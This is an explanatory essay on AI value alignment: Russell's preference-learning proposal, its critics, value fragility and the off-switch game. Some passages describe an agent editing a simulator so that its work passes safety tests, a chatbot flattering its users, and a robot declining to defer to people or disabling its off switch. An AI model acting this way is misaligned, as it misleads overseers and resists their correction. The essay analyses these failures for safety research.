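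Large numbers of people make this worse. If 100 people each have a c of −0.01 towards Bob, his well-being has no effect on the total. If there are 150 of them, the machine can raise the total by hurting him, even though each of them only mildly dislikes him. Kindness can also put a person at a disadvantage. If Bob cares about Alice and she is indifferent to him, her well-being counts more than his, so the machine will tend to favour her. Russell observes that Bob would be content with this, as he might be if Alice were his newborn daughter, but it is harder to accept if she is a selfish colleague.

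Harsanyi left sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the sum of preferences, because goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt another. Russell agrees that designers could reasonably put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales" here. In his slides he also proposes giving zero weight to pride and envy, but in his book he is less sure, because these feelings are common and may be essential to self-esteem. They are also hard to isolate. If Alice cares a great deal about Bob but envies him, she may behave just as she would if she cared a little and felt no envy.

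Leaving out sadistic preferences introduces a moral standard that the machine did not learn just by finding out what people want. Behaviour can reveal a wish to hurt people as clearly as it reveals any other wish. Russell could reply that other people's behaviour supplies the standard, since he told Quanta Magazine that machines could learn from who wins medals and who goes to jail. But governments have also jailed people for their religion or for whom they loved, and a machine that ignored whatever most people condemned would ignore those prisoners' wishes too. Someone has to decide that a preference should be discounted for being cruel but not for being heretical.

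A rule that ignored all preferences about other people would ignore both a sadist's wish to hurt them and a saint's wish to help them. It would also ignore a parent's wish for a child to recover. Ignoring only negative preferences seems better, but that rule would exclude a victim's wish for their attacker to go to prison. Designers can defend any of these rules, but they have to choose one, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's learner needs normative assumptions to recognise a mistake.

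Russell told Gardels that if a deeply held religious belief required killing someone, for no other good reason, that person's right to life would win "every time". He said that this puts an upper bound on the weight a machine could give to such beliefs. But if the machine adds up preferences, limiting each believer's weight isn't enough. If the victim's death counts as a loss of a million units and each believer can gain at most one, two million believers can outweigh the victim. For the victim to win every time, the machine needs a rule that no total can override, and the simple utilitarian machine in Russell's example doesn't have one. Most people would welcome such a rule, but it can't come from adding up preferences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell lists the preferences of evil individuals among the open problems, along with status-seeking and comparing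 preferences between people.

### Principles that different people could accept

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, thinks people should choose the moral standard openly. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), he argues that the main task is to find principles that people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept as fair. He rejects the alternative of discovering the true morality and programming it into machines as the main task, because many people would still disagree with that morality. He suggests three ways of finding such fair principles.

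One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, or principles that people already support for different reasons. Gabriel considers human rights especially promising because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain justifications for them. A right to life would give Russell the rule he needs against the two million believers. The word "reasonable" also matters here, since the believers would presumably reject the principle, and Gabriel's approach doesn't require their agreement. Human rights would help less with ordinary conflicts, such as the choice between X and Y.

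Gabriel's next suggestion comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society or their moral views. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, open to human control and widely beneficial. Beyond that, the result depends on how people reason behind the veil. Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to defend adding up. A townsperson with a 60% chance of being in the first group would expect 0.6 units from X and 1.2 from Y, and would choose Y. Rawls thought that people would protect whoever ended up worst off. In the town, that also favours Y, because the losers would each lose 1 unit under Y and 3 under X. But if the second group's scale were halved, Harsanyi's townsperson would be indifferent, while Rawls's would still choose Y. Both would need to know how much the plans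 mattered to each group.

The last approach is to combine people's views directly. Gabriel sees more promise in voting and broad public discussion than in calculating a single ranking, partly because people are more likely to regard the outcome as legitimate. The townspeople would choose X if they voted today. If they talked first, the 40% could explain why Y mattered so much to them, and some of the others, who prefer X by only one unit, might change their minds.

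## Whether machines should follow the values people show

The fifth premise of the shared-values hypothesis is that a machine should serve people's preferences. Watching people can show what they want, but it doesn't follow that they ought to want it, or that anyone ought to help them get it. If talking would lead some of the townspeople to change their minds, a machine that started on plan X before they talked would have done what they wanted at the time and still served them badly.

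Suppose Frank has $5,000 and spends it on a motorcycle. He doesn't know that its engine is about to fail, and if he did, he would buy a sound one at the same price. He would be better off spending the money on an operation for his bad knee, which he keeps postponing even though he understands the consequences. His sister, who lent him the $5,000, needs it back this week to pay her rent.

| Standard | What it favours | What a machine would need |
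|---|---|---|
| What Frank chooses | This motorcycle | To watch him |
| What he would choose if informed | A sound motorcycle | To know what he wants from a motorcycle, and to inspect the engines |
| What is good for him | The knee operation | A view about what makes a life go well |
| What is morally right | Repaying his sister | A view about debts and promises |

Some philosophers would say that what is good for Frank is simply what he would want if he were fully informed, including about what his knee will feel like at 70. Russell defines preferences similarly in *Human Compatible*, as what someone would choose after watching two films of lives they might lead, each so detailed that watching it amounts to living that life. Frank might well choose the operation after that. Russell therefore doesn't intend the machine to serve whatever Frank does at the dealer's, and critics who assume he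 does misunderstand his proposal. But Frank could still not care about his sister's rent after watching both films.

The premise has a respectable defence. Frank knows more about what riding means to him than any engineer does, and people have often justified cruelty as being for the victim's own good, so deferring to Frank may be the best policy even if he is sometimes wrong about his own interests. This defence is much weaker when it comes to his sister.

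A 2017 essay on the politics blog Duck of Minerva focuses on that weakness. When pressed, AI researchers usually said "value-aligned" meant aligned with the user's values, which a political scientist would call preferences. But rights and duties are supposed to hold whatever the user wants. The essay describes a hypothetical app, designed to be the user's best friend, that cancels a stressed user's meetings and sends the user somewhere remote instead of to lunch, on the grounds that the user has enough friends. These two failures don't count against the premise, because the user wanted the meetings and the lunch and the app went against those wishes. The harder case is a user who really does hate people and whom the app understands perfectly. The essay concludes that an AI needs to know when to refuse.

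### The 2016 dispute about whose values

The most public version of the objection was Adam Elkus's *How to Be Good*, published in the online magazine Slate in April 2016. It responded to the Quanta Magazine interview in which Russell had talked about getting the basics right. Elkus wrote that social scientists had concluded twenty years earlier that intelligent machines always reflect the communities around them. A Japanese robot that looks after elderly people, for example, behaves acceptably only because its programmers understand Japanese society. For Elkus, the real question was therefore "which humans ought to decide those values".

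Elkus doubted that supporters of Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders would agree on much. His Slate article also cites research by the psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan, who found that broad claims about human psychology drawn from Western experiments often fail elsewhere. Elkus thought that Russell's talk of trade-offs and value functions assumed that a machine should be an "artificial utilitarian". He asked whether a machine that learned values from films would learn about American race relations from *The Birth of a Nation*, which celebrates the Ku Klux Klan. He also asked what gave "Western, well-off, white male cisgender scientists" like Russell the right to determine how a machine encodes human values.

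Six days later, Conn (2016) replied in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Conn accused Elkus of inventing a position for Russell from snippets of one interview. In a talk at the physics laboratory CERN that January, Russell had listed differences between individuals and cultures among the obvious difficulties. He wanted machines to learn from the entire human race, past and present, as far as possible. A machine could watch every film instead of one, read the reviews, and follow how the public's reactions changed over the years. Conn expected societies, governments and the robots' owners to decide which values a robot took on.

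Matt Scherer, who wrote a blog on law and AI, was more sympathetic to Elkus in *Too smart for our own good?*, which the Future of Life Institute republished. He agreed that Elkus was attacking strawmen, and was amused that Elkus had told Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, to brush up on the history of AI. But he thought Elkus had noticed, almost by accident, that AI researchers take contested ethical ideas for granted. Ayn Rand found utilitarianism repugnantly collectivist, and Pope John Paul II objected that it ignored the will of God. After the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman prayed that God would guide Americans to use atomic power for His purposes, and did not mention benefiting humanity. Such views are rarely represented at AI safety conferences. Scherer suspected that Elkus and Russell disagreed less than Elkus believed.

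Conn's answer about *The Birth of a Nation* is good, and Russell later strengthened it. He wrote in 2019 that the human record includes propaganda, so machines should treat what people communicate as moves in a game and not as statements of fact. Still, more evidence doesn't settle the matter. In 1915 the film was a huge success with white audiences, while Black Americans campaigned against it. A machine that judged the film by the size of its audience would have rated it good then and bad now. Discovering that the film's history was false would help, but to side with today's viewers on the moral question, the machine would need a reason to think that opinion had improved and not merely changed.

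The point about Trump and Sanders supporters fails against Russell, who wants a separate model of each person and doesn't need them to agree. Elkus's point about utilitarianism is stronger, because Russell's book starts from the simple approach of counting everyone equally, which he compares to the utilitarian slogan about the greatest happiness. Weighing one thing against another, however, doesn't make anyone a utilitarian.

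Russell later quoted the line about cisgender scientists as an example of the confusion that led him to write about preferences instead of values. Russell's identity has no bearing on whether the method would work, but somebody has to choose whose behaviour a machine records, what it treats as a mistake and how much each person counts. Elkus's question still applies to these choices, and Conn agreed that it was important.

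### Rules, reasons and accountability

Even if a machine learns from the right people, it might learn the wrong kind of thing. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that people judge an action by its intention, the reasons for it, the norms that apply, and what the person would have done in other circumstances. Someone who opens a fire hydrant, for example, may want to put out a fire or cool some children in a heatwave, and there may be drought rules against wasting water. A list of the person's preferences leaves much of this out. The criticism therefore applies to the hypothesis's first premise, that behaviour is informative enough, as well as to its fifth.

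One example from Arnold and colleagues is a simulated shopper with $50 who sees a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to the shopper. Buying it brings a gain of 30. Stealing it brings an average gain of 60 − 100p, where p is the chance of getting caught and 100 is the penalty. Stealing therefore pays better when p is below 0.3, and they conclude that a machine that learned from such shoppers would learn to shoplift.

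Russell replies that a machine that studies people's motives needn't make the same choices, "any more than criminologists become criminals". That is true, but a machine that understood this shopper perfectly, and gave no weight to anyone else, would still steal the trinket for the shopper whenever the risk was low. To refrain, it has to count the shopkeeper's interests too, as Russell intends. Even then, if a dollar matters equally to both of them, paying the $30 only moves money from one to the other, so their combined welfare is the same whether or not the shopper pays, apart from any punishment. The machine would have to add in the shopkeeper's anger and the cost of locks and cameras before it concluded that the theft was wrong, whereas most people think theft is wrong without doing this calculation.

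Other norms depend on what has already happened. If two flatmates wash up on alternate nights, whose turn it is depends on who did it yesterday, even though the dirty kitchen looks the same every evening. In standard inverse reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the present situation, the action and its immediate result, so there is always a best policy that does the same thing every evening. That policy breaks the flatmates' rule half the time. Arnold and colleagues prove this for a similar abstract case.

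A designer can fix the problem by including whose turn it is in the description of the kitchen, but must then know which parts of the past matter, because a learner that recorded everything would never encounter the same situation twice. The problem seems to lie in one way of writing preferences down, since Russell's utilities over whole futures can represent turn-taking. However, many more sets of preferences over whole futures will fit the same behaviour.

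The complaint about accountability is harder to answer. When a machine does something harmful, people want to know why and to correct it before the mistake gets worse. If somebody asks a robot why it is standing in a queue, it could answer that it has learned that this is what queueing is, that it wants a ticket, or that this is how queues work. Only the last answer gives the norm, which a learned set of reward weights doesn't contain.

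Arnold and colleagues propose storing norms as explicit logical statements. The machine then seeks reward only through the actions that best satisfy those norms, so in a small grid it passes up an easy but forbidden goal for a permitted one. People can read, debate and change such rules, which is an advantage, although a visible rule can still be a bad one. Machines can also learn explicit rules by watching, though the newcomer in the orchard accepted many that didn't exist. Chatbots can now give reasons for almost anything they do, but this makes them accountable only if the reasons actually guided the action.

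### How a machine could learn what matters for its own sake

People value some things as a means, such as money, and others for their own sake, such as feeling well. A machine that serves people's values has to learn the second kind, which philosophers call final values. If an old argument is right, nothing can learn them. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, traces the argument to Aristotle and Hume. Learning means adjusting something according to a measure of success. A system that adjusts a goal this way is pursuing whatever the measure tracks, and the goal is only a means to it. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, learned to value its queen, but it will give up the queen to win, which it did not learn to value.

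Petersen answers that a goal can stay fixed while the system learns what the goal involves. He borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine whose goal is to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. The machine's beliefs about the contents change while its goal stays the same. Russell's machine works the same way, with human preferences in place of the envelope's contents.

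People may do something similar. Scrooge, in *A Christmas Carol*, seems to give up the final goal of hoarding money for that of spreading good cheer. Or perhaps he always wanted to be happy but had a poor idea of how. A machine that had watched him for most of his life would have helped him hoard. The ghosts did better by showing him his past and a possible future, which closely resembles the two-film test Russell uses to define a preference.

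Petersen suggests giving a machine a goal as vague as happiness by combining many simple signals, including smiles, laughter, what people report about their lives, brain scans and the absence of coercion. Yudkowsky has warned that a machine rewarded for smiles alone might cover the world in tiny smiley faces. If the signals are varied enough to conflict, the machine may have to look for the one thing underlying most of them. Petersen admits to a "recipe problem": nobody knows the right mixture, and after a failed attempt with a very capable machine, there could be no chance to try again.

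If Petersen is right, a machine can learn nearly everything about what people care about. But it can't use the same method to learn that it should care about those things itself. Its designers have to give it that goal, which in Russell's case is the fifth premise.

### Wanting little because one has little

A system that can revise its idea of its goal may drift towards a goal that is easier to reach. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", and mentions that people do it too when they decide that the grapes they can't reach were probably sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued that people who live with poverty or oppression adapt their preferences in this way to the little they have. One of Sen's examples is a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a terrible famine. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with only 2.5% of the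 widows, even though widows were among the most deprived people in the region.

Low expectations are a serious problem for a machine that adds up preferences. Suppose a new clinic would be worth 2 units each to villagers who have never had a doctor and don't expect one, and 5 units each to the same number of people in a city that already has three clinics. The machine would build the city's fourth clinic, even if its model of the villagers and its comparison between them and the city were perfectly accurate.

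Giving people more information helps if they are resigned because they don't know what is possible. But Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that people don't adapt to oppression by learning. Their new preferences are no better informed than their old ones, so a machine can't choose between them on that basis. Russell himself writes that the plasticity of preferences is "a serious philosophical challenge" to provably beneficial AI.

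On the other hand, it can be insulting to dismiss what poor people say they want, and adaptation is often healthy. Someone who gives up hope of playing professional football and comes to love coaching hasn't been wronged. A machine could look at what people choose once they have more options, or at what similar people who already have more options choose. This would be useful evidence, and Russell's principles allow it. But people who get more also learn to expect more, so the machine would be comparing two sets of adapted preferences. It would have to assume that the preferences people form with more options deserve more trust, which is plausible but is another normative assumption, like those a learner needs to recognise mistakes.

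### Roles in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and question whether preferences are the right thing to align machines with. They call the usual approach "preferentist" and break it into four assumptions:

- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility.
- Aligning a machine with one person means satisfying that person's preferences.
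- Aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

A preference is only a ranking, so it leaves out the reasons behind it. Two viewers can prefer the same film, one because it is funnier and the other because it is shorter, but they will want different films tomorrow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want machines to model the concepts people use to judge things, such as humour, health and helpfulness, and how people combine those judgements into a decision.

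They also deny that people can always rank their options. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom may prefer neither to the other. The two needn't be equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in one country would settle the choice, and it often wouldn't.

Petersen takes the opposite view of a milder case, in which the decision theorist Howard Raiffa had to choose between jobs at Columbia and Harvard. Petersen uses invented scores to illustrate the problem.

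| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

Petersen thinks some weights must be better than others, because people agonise over such choices as though there were an answer to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that sometimes there is no answer. If so, a machine that scores every option may steer people towards a career or a country before they have formed a preference about it.

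They accept scores for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. For a general assistant, they propose standards that suit its role and that everyone with a stake in it has agreed on. Professions already work somewhat like this. A good doctor won't prescribe antibiotics for a cold, however much the patient wants them.

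In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company had begun training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and said afterwards that this may have contributed to the flattery. Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues reported experiments in which people discussed a personal conflict with a chatbot. Those given a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace than those given a less flattering one, yet they rated its answers more highly and were keener to use it again. A chatbot that followed this preference for flattery would have left them, and the people they had quarrelled with, worse off.

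The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is closer to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. In it, Anthropic asks the model to consider a user's deeper goals and long-term wellbeing as well as the immediate request, without being paternalistic.

Russell could reply that people's wishes about how assistants should behave are preferences too, and his definition is broad enough to include them. The main difference between the two approaches would then be that a role can rule something out completely, while a preference can always be outweighed by a stronger one. Roles also need to be justified. In 1900 many people agreed about what made a good servant or a good wife, and a machine that enforced those standards would have done harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards, which would have given the servants and wives a say.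 They offer this as a research agenda, without claiming a decisive argument for it.

### Learning from praise, blame and regret

Russell expects the machine to learn from much more than people's behaviour, though critics of the fifth premise often picture one that sees only what people do. In his 2017 talk, he considered a robot that watches its owner sneak to the fridge at night. The robot wouldn't copy the owner, and might help them resist the urge. This concedes something to the critics, because the robot would have to side with the owner's wish to eat less, even though the trip to the fridge is evidence of a wish to eat. Russell makes a larger concession when he lets designers discount sadistic preferences.

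Praise, blame and regret can show which wishes people endorse. If Frank buys the motorcycle and later wishes he had fixed his knee, a machine can learn something from his regret that it couldn't learn from the purchase. It can also learn from his sister's anger that other people think he owed her the money. This evidence largely answers Arnold and colleagues, because people tend to give reasons and cite norms when they blame each other.

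These reactions also have gaps and errors. Few people are praised for not stealing, so the most widely accepted rules may show up least in people's reactions. People regret reasonable gambles that turned out badly. They have also blamed one another for marrying outside their race or caste, and some of those blamed came to feel ashamed. Learning from blame therefore requires a judgement about whose blame to trust, as well as a record of people's reactions.

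A machine might instead learn how people think moral questions should be settled. A commenter on the Duck of Minerva essay suggested asking whether the user or the community would judge an action acceptable, and comparing the action with a large collection of earlier cases. Petersen favours reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. In 2025 Sydney Levine and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan and Gabriel, proposed that machines estimate what the people affected would agree to, and use rules of thumb when working this out fully would take too long.

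Each of these proposals could correct a preference that most people hold, which observation alone can't do. But each would have a machine serve the conclusions people would reach by a particular method instead of the preferences they show, and people disagree about methods too. Some would settle a question about assisted dying by scripture, and others by a vote or by the patient's own decision. Even a machine that had learned all three methods perfectly would have to choose one before it could act.

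## Whether learning the basics is enough for safety

The last premise of the shared-values hypothesis is that correctly learning the core values people share is enough to prevent grave harm. A machine that only has to avoid disaster may never need to choose between scripture, a vote and the patient's own decision. Russell relied on this premise when he told Quanta Magazine in 2015 that a machine with the basics right could not be very harmful.

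The premise is easier to defend if "grave harm" means only mass death and injury than if it also includes a future in which everybody survives but has lost most of what made life worth living. People who disagree about the premise often mean different things by "grave harm".

### The case for the basics

People agree most about the worst things a machine could do. A machine doesn't need to learn people's views on opera, taxes or God to predict that they would object to a plan that killed a billion people. People disagree about taxes, but a country can survive a bad tax and repeal it later.

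Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, accept that most people share some basic values. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that a supermajority of people would choose for life on Earth not to die out. This is their answer to people who call alignment meaningless because humans have different goals.

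They doubt that anyone can build a machine that wants the right things. They suggest that people wince when a stranger stubs a toe because human ancestors used their own brains as a template for guessing what others felt. A machine has no toes and no such brain, so it may learn that stubbed toes hurt without caring. Russell's design still requires someone to build in that concern.

The core would also have to contain more than a wish to stay alive and uninjured. Russell's carbon dioxide machine ended humanity without injuring anyone, so the core must include a wish for humanity to continue. A machine could also keep everyone alive and uninjured by confining them to padded rooms, so the core must include some freedom too. Each addition makes the core protect people better, but also makes it less obvious that everyone shares it.

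A defender could reply that a machine would learn all this by observation, along with how people trade safety against other things. But a machine that had learned those trade-offs would know much more than the basics.

### Goods that the machine leaves out

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future could preserve almost everything people value and still be worth almost nothing. He imagined a mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition, which might work out the best possible experience and replay it forever. Another mind might care about the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends, but not about whether any of it was real. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, with nobody to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure this was possible.

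Yudkowsky claimed that more than one value would be fatal to omit, but not that every value would be. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would damage the future most.

The AI researcher Katja Grace has objected that human faces are "fragile" in the same sense as human values, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. Yet programs that learn to draw faces from examples almost never forget the nose. This is a good defence of value learning, since forgetting a whole component is a mistake one would expect from a written list. But drawing typical faces doesn't test what happens when a program searches for an extreme. In 2015 Anh Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would get the highest possible scores from image-recognition programs. They found patterns that people couldn't recognise but that the programs identified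 as familiar objects with near certainty.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a formal version of the worry about omissions. In their model, a person always wants more of each of several goods, but resources are limited, so the goods can't all increase without limit. A robot pursues a goal that includes only some of these goods. If the world eventually settles into a fixed state, every omitted good ends up at its lowest possible level, because the robot could otherwise give up a little more of it to get more of an included one.

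One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they tell the machine to maximise only the first two. The site's total value is the sum of its scores on these four measures. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. The site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

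| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The machine's own score rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1. The total also rises at first, so the designers would have good reason to be pleased with the machine until the total had already begun to fall.

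A fall from 16 to 14.1 is hardly a catastrophe. The losses stop there because pushing a score below zero would not free any more attention. For the theorem to guarantee losses of any size, three further things have to be true:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This happens, for instance, if extra units of each good matter less and less compared with the resources they use.
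- At least one unlisted good can fall low enough to do that much damage.
- The machine pursues the same goal to its limit.

A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer summarised the result as roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some region of the possibilities is arbitrarily bad. The meta-review also recorded a concern about how well the results apply to real settings.

The theorem therefore threatens the premise only if the core leaves out something whose loss would be disastrous. Leaving out variety in television would at worst bore people. Leaving out clean air could kill everybody, but a machine that values survival and knows how lungs work would protect the air anyway. A core that included everything people need to survive would pass the survival standard, but it could still fail the higher standard, because many things that make life worth living aren't needed for survival.

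### How much a machine would need to know

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a broader argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* about a very capable agent whose designers judge it by outcomes and fix its goal before it learns about its environment. A robot has to be competent to cause a catastrophe. An untrained robot that moved at random would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.

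In one example, an AI agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The designers could fix any particular loophole once they noticed it, but they couldn't list all of them in advance.

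Marklund and colleagues prove a minimum for how much information about people's preferences a safe goal must contain:

bits of information ≥ D ÷ a

Here a is the highest value, across all outcomes, of the average chance that a capable agent could bring about that outcome if it tried. D measures how much better the result must be than what pursuing an arbitrary goal would produce. If the result must score at least 0.5 on a scale where an arbitrary goal scores about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the goal then needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is smaller than many photo files.

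Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to need vastly more information. Describing a single outcome in full might take terabytes, and a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the first choices proved unattainable. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on these numbers, which it doesn't determine.

The theorem also assumes that knowing how people feel about one outcome reveals nothing about how they feel about any other. The shared-values hypothesis assumes almost the opposite. For example, someone who would hate a flood that killed a million people would presumably hate a plague that did the same.

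Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups and people value every outcome in a group equally. They doubt that this helps much, because they expect similar outcomes to be about equally attainable. A group would then be no easier to reach than a single outcome. This expectation seems doubtful for a group as broad as "nobody dies", which a capable machine could nearly always reach. If a were close to 1, the minimum in the example would be only a few bits.

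Both papers find that the problems they describe are less severe if people can keep correcting the machine. Marklund and colleagues recommend limiting the machine's capabilities or updating its goal as it works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a machine with an incomplete goal can keep improving things if people regularly change which goods it pursues. Their proof requires that the machine not waste resources and that it change the world slowly enough for people to react. Without the condition about waste, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch the machine off immediately.

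### Human differences under the same argument

The general argument for fragility is that two sets of values can agree in ordinary cases but diverge in extreme ones, and a powerful optimiser will bring about extreme cases. Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), points out that this argument applies to humans as well as machines. If small differences in values are disastrous, the differences between humans should be too.

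Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with simulated experiences, or with repeating the best one forever. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would destroy nearly all value if they controlled the future. Carlsmith also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. They would agree about most hospitals, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might leave it empty.

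Anyone who thinks value is fragile has to explain why differences in values between humans are less dangerous than differences between humans and machines. They could say that people would agree if they reflected enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. They could accept that they should trust almost no other human with the future. Or they could concede that small differences are often harmless, in which case a machine with roughly human values might be harmless too. Carlsmith thinks many people would make a far better future than one full of paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal.

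This helps Russell's side, but less than it first appears to. Stalin knew that people want to live, and he still had millions of them killed. People with different values mostly live together peacefully, which Carlsmith attributes partly to checks and balances that stop anyone from taking complete control. A machine much more powerful than everyone else could escape those checks. Having many such machines wouldn't solve the problem either if none of them cared about people.

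A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay extended the argument to population growth. Most people are probably better off in a world of eight billion than in one of 800 million, so adding powerful beings with different values need not make things worse for those already here. The reader accepted that the comparison could fail if machines were warlike, stood outside human culture or formed a coalition against people.

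### Choices that nobody has faced

A machine that can predict how people behave in familiar situations may not be able to predict what they would want in new ones. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* argues that this problem grows with the machine's abilities. A music service only has to predict which songs people will like, and it can compare each listener with millions of others. A machine that can invent new technologies has to predict how people would value unprecedented results.

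The author, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx, proposes inferring some values from others. He has never met the French president's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin surely values health and a scorpion threatens it. Put simply, his formula is:

value of an outcome = what it is worth for its own sake + the difference it makes to other things the person values

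He illustrates this with Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose having flu would be worth −100 to her, and the vaccination cuts her chance of getting it from 30% to 10%. The protection is worth 20, so if a sore arm is worth −3, the vaccination is worth 17 overall. A learner given only Miriam's visit to the clinic might infer that she liked being vaccinated. If it had also learned her reason for going, it could predict that she would want to avoid sitting next to someone with flu.

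The same reasoning applies to new kinds of disaster. Suppose engineers propose to cool the planet with a permanent haze that would turn the sky orange. If the haze raised the chance of a famine from 1% to 5%, and a famine were worth −10,000, the extra risk alone would be worth −400. A machine could work this out even if nobody had ever lived under an orange sky. De Font-Reaulx concludes that a normal human attitude to large catastrophes should be easy to infer, which supports the premise by the survival standard.

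His method is less helpful with things people value for their own sake. A machine using it can't work out whether people would mind an orange sky if the haze did no other harm, however much it reasons about famine.

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay had argued about this distinction in a discussion preserved as *What is human morals and metamorals?*. One pointed out that the chess computer Deep Blue judged positions using a formula with 8,000 parts, and that someone who lost the formula could build a replacement if they knew its purpose was to win. Another replied that this would not help if Deep Blue valued the 8,000 parts for their own sake, as people value many things.

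### The off-switch game

Russell's main reply to these difficulties is that a machine unsure of what people want would let them switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, works out under what conditions it would do so.

In the game, a robot is considering an act that might help or harm a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to get the best result for the person, but only the person knows what the act is worth.

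Suppose the act is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 otherwise. Switching off is worth 0. The other choices are worth:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4
- Waiting, if the person never makes a mistake: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4

The robot does better by waiting because the person will veto the act only if it is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a person who makes no mistakes, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could either help or harm. This depends on the veto carrying information about the act, so a robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning that might switch it off at random.

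If the person makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 4 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 5 = 1.52, which is still better than acting at once. But this advantage disappears as the robot becomes more confident that the act is good.

| Probability that the act is good | Act at once | Wait for a faultless person | Wait for a person who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 1.52 |
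| 0.90 | 3.10 | 3.60 | 2.78 |
| 0.98 | 3.82 | 3.92 | 3.12 |

With the fallible person, the robot stops waiting once it is more than about 83% sure. It still aims to help, but it expects the person's mistakes to do more harm than the veto would prevent. Sometimes this is the right policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the toddler switch it off.

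The 20% error rate is more pessimistic than the original paper's assumption that people seldom make mistakes when much is at stake. If the person follows the noisily rational rule with β = 1, they will wrongly veto the good act 1.8% of the time and wrongly allow the bad one 0.7% of the time, and the robot will keep asking until it is about 98.6% sure. That is reassuring if people are more careful about important decisions, but someone who has to approve a complicated engineering plan could miss a fatal flaw as easily as a trivial one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reworks the game so that researchers can calculate the robot's best choice under other assumptions about human error.

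Knowing the basics makes a machine more willing to defer. Suppose the bad outcome is worth −5,000 instead of −5, and the person still errs 20% of the time. The robot will act without asking only if it is more than 99.98% sure that the act is good. If it is less than about 99.7% sure, it will switch itself off without asking, because the person is too likely to approve a disaster. A machine that has learned how much people fear catastrophes therefore has a strong reason to be cautious, provided it recognises that an act might cause one.

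Designers can't get the same protection by making a robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is easier to switch off but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's veto. If it had other sources of information, the robot might disable its off switch, study those sources and then decide for itself.

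### When a confident machine is wrong

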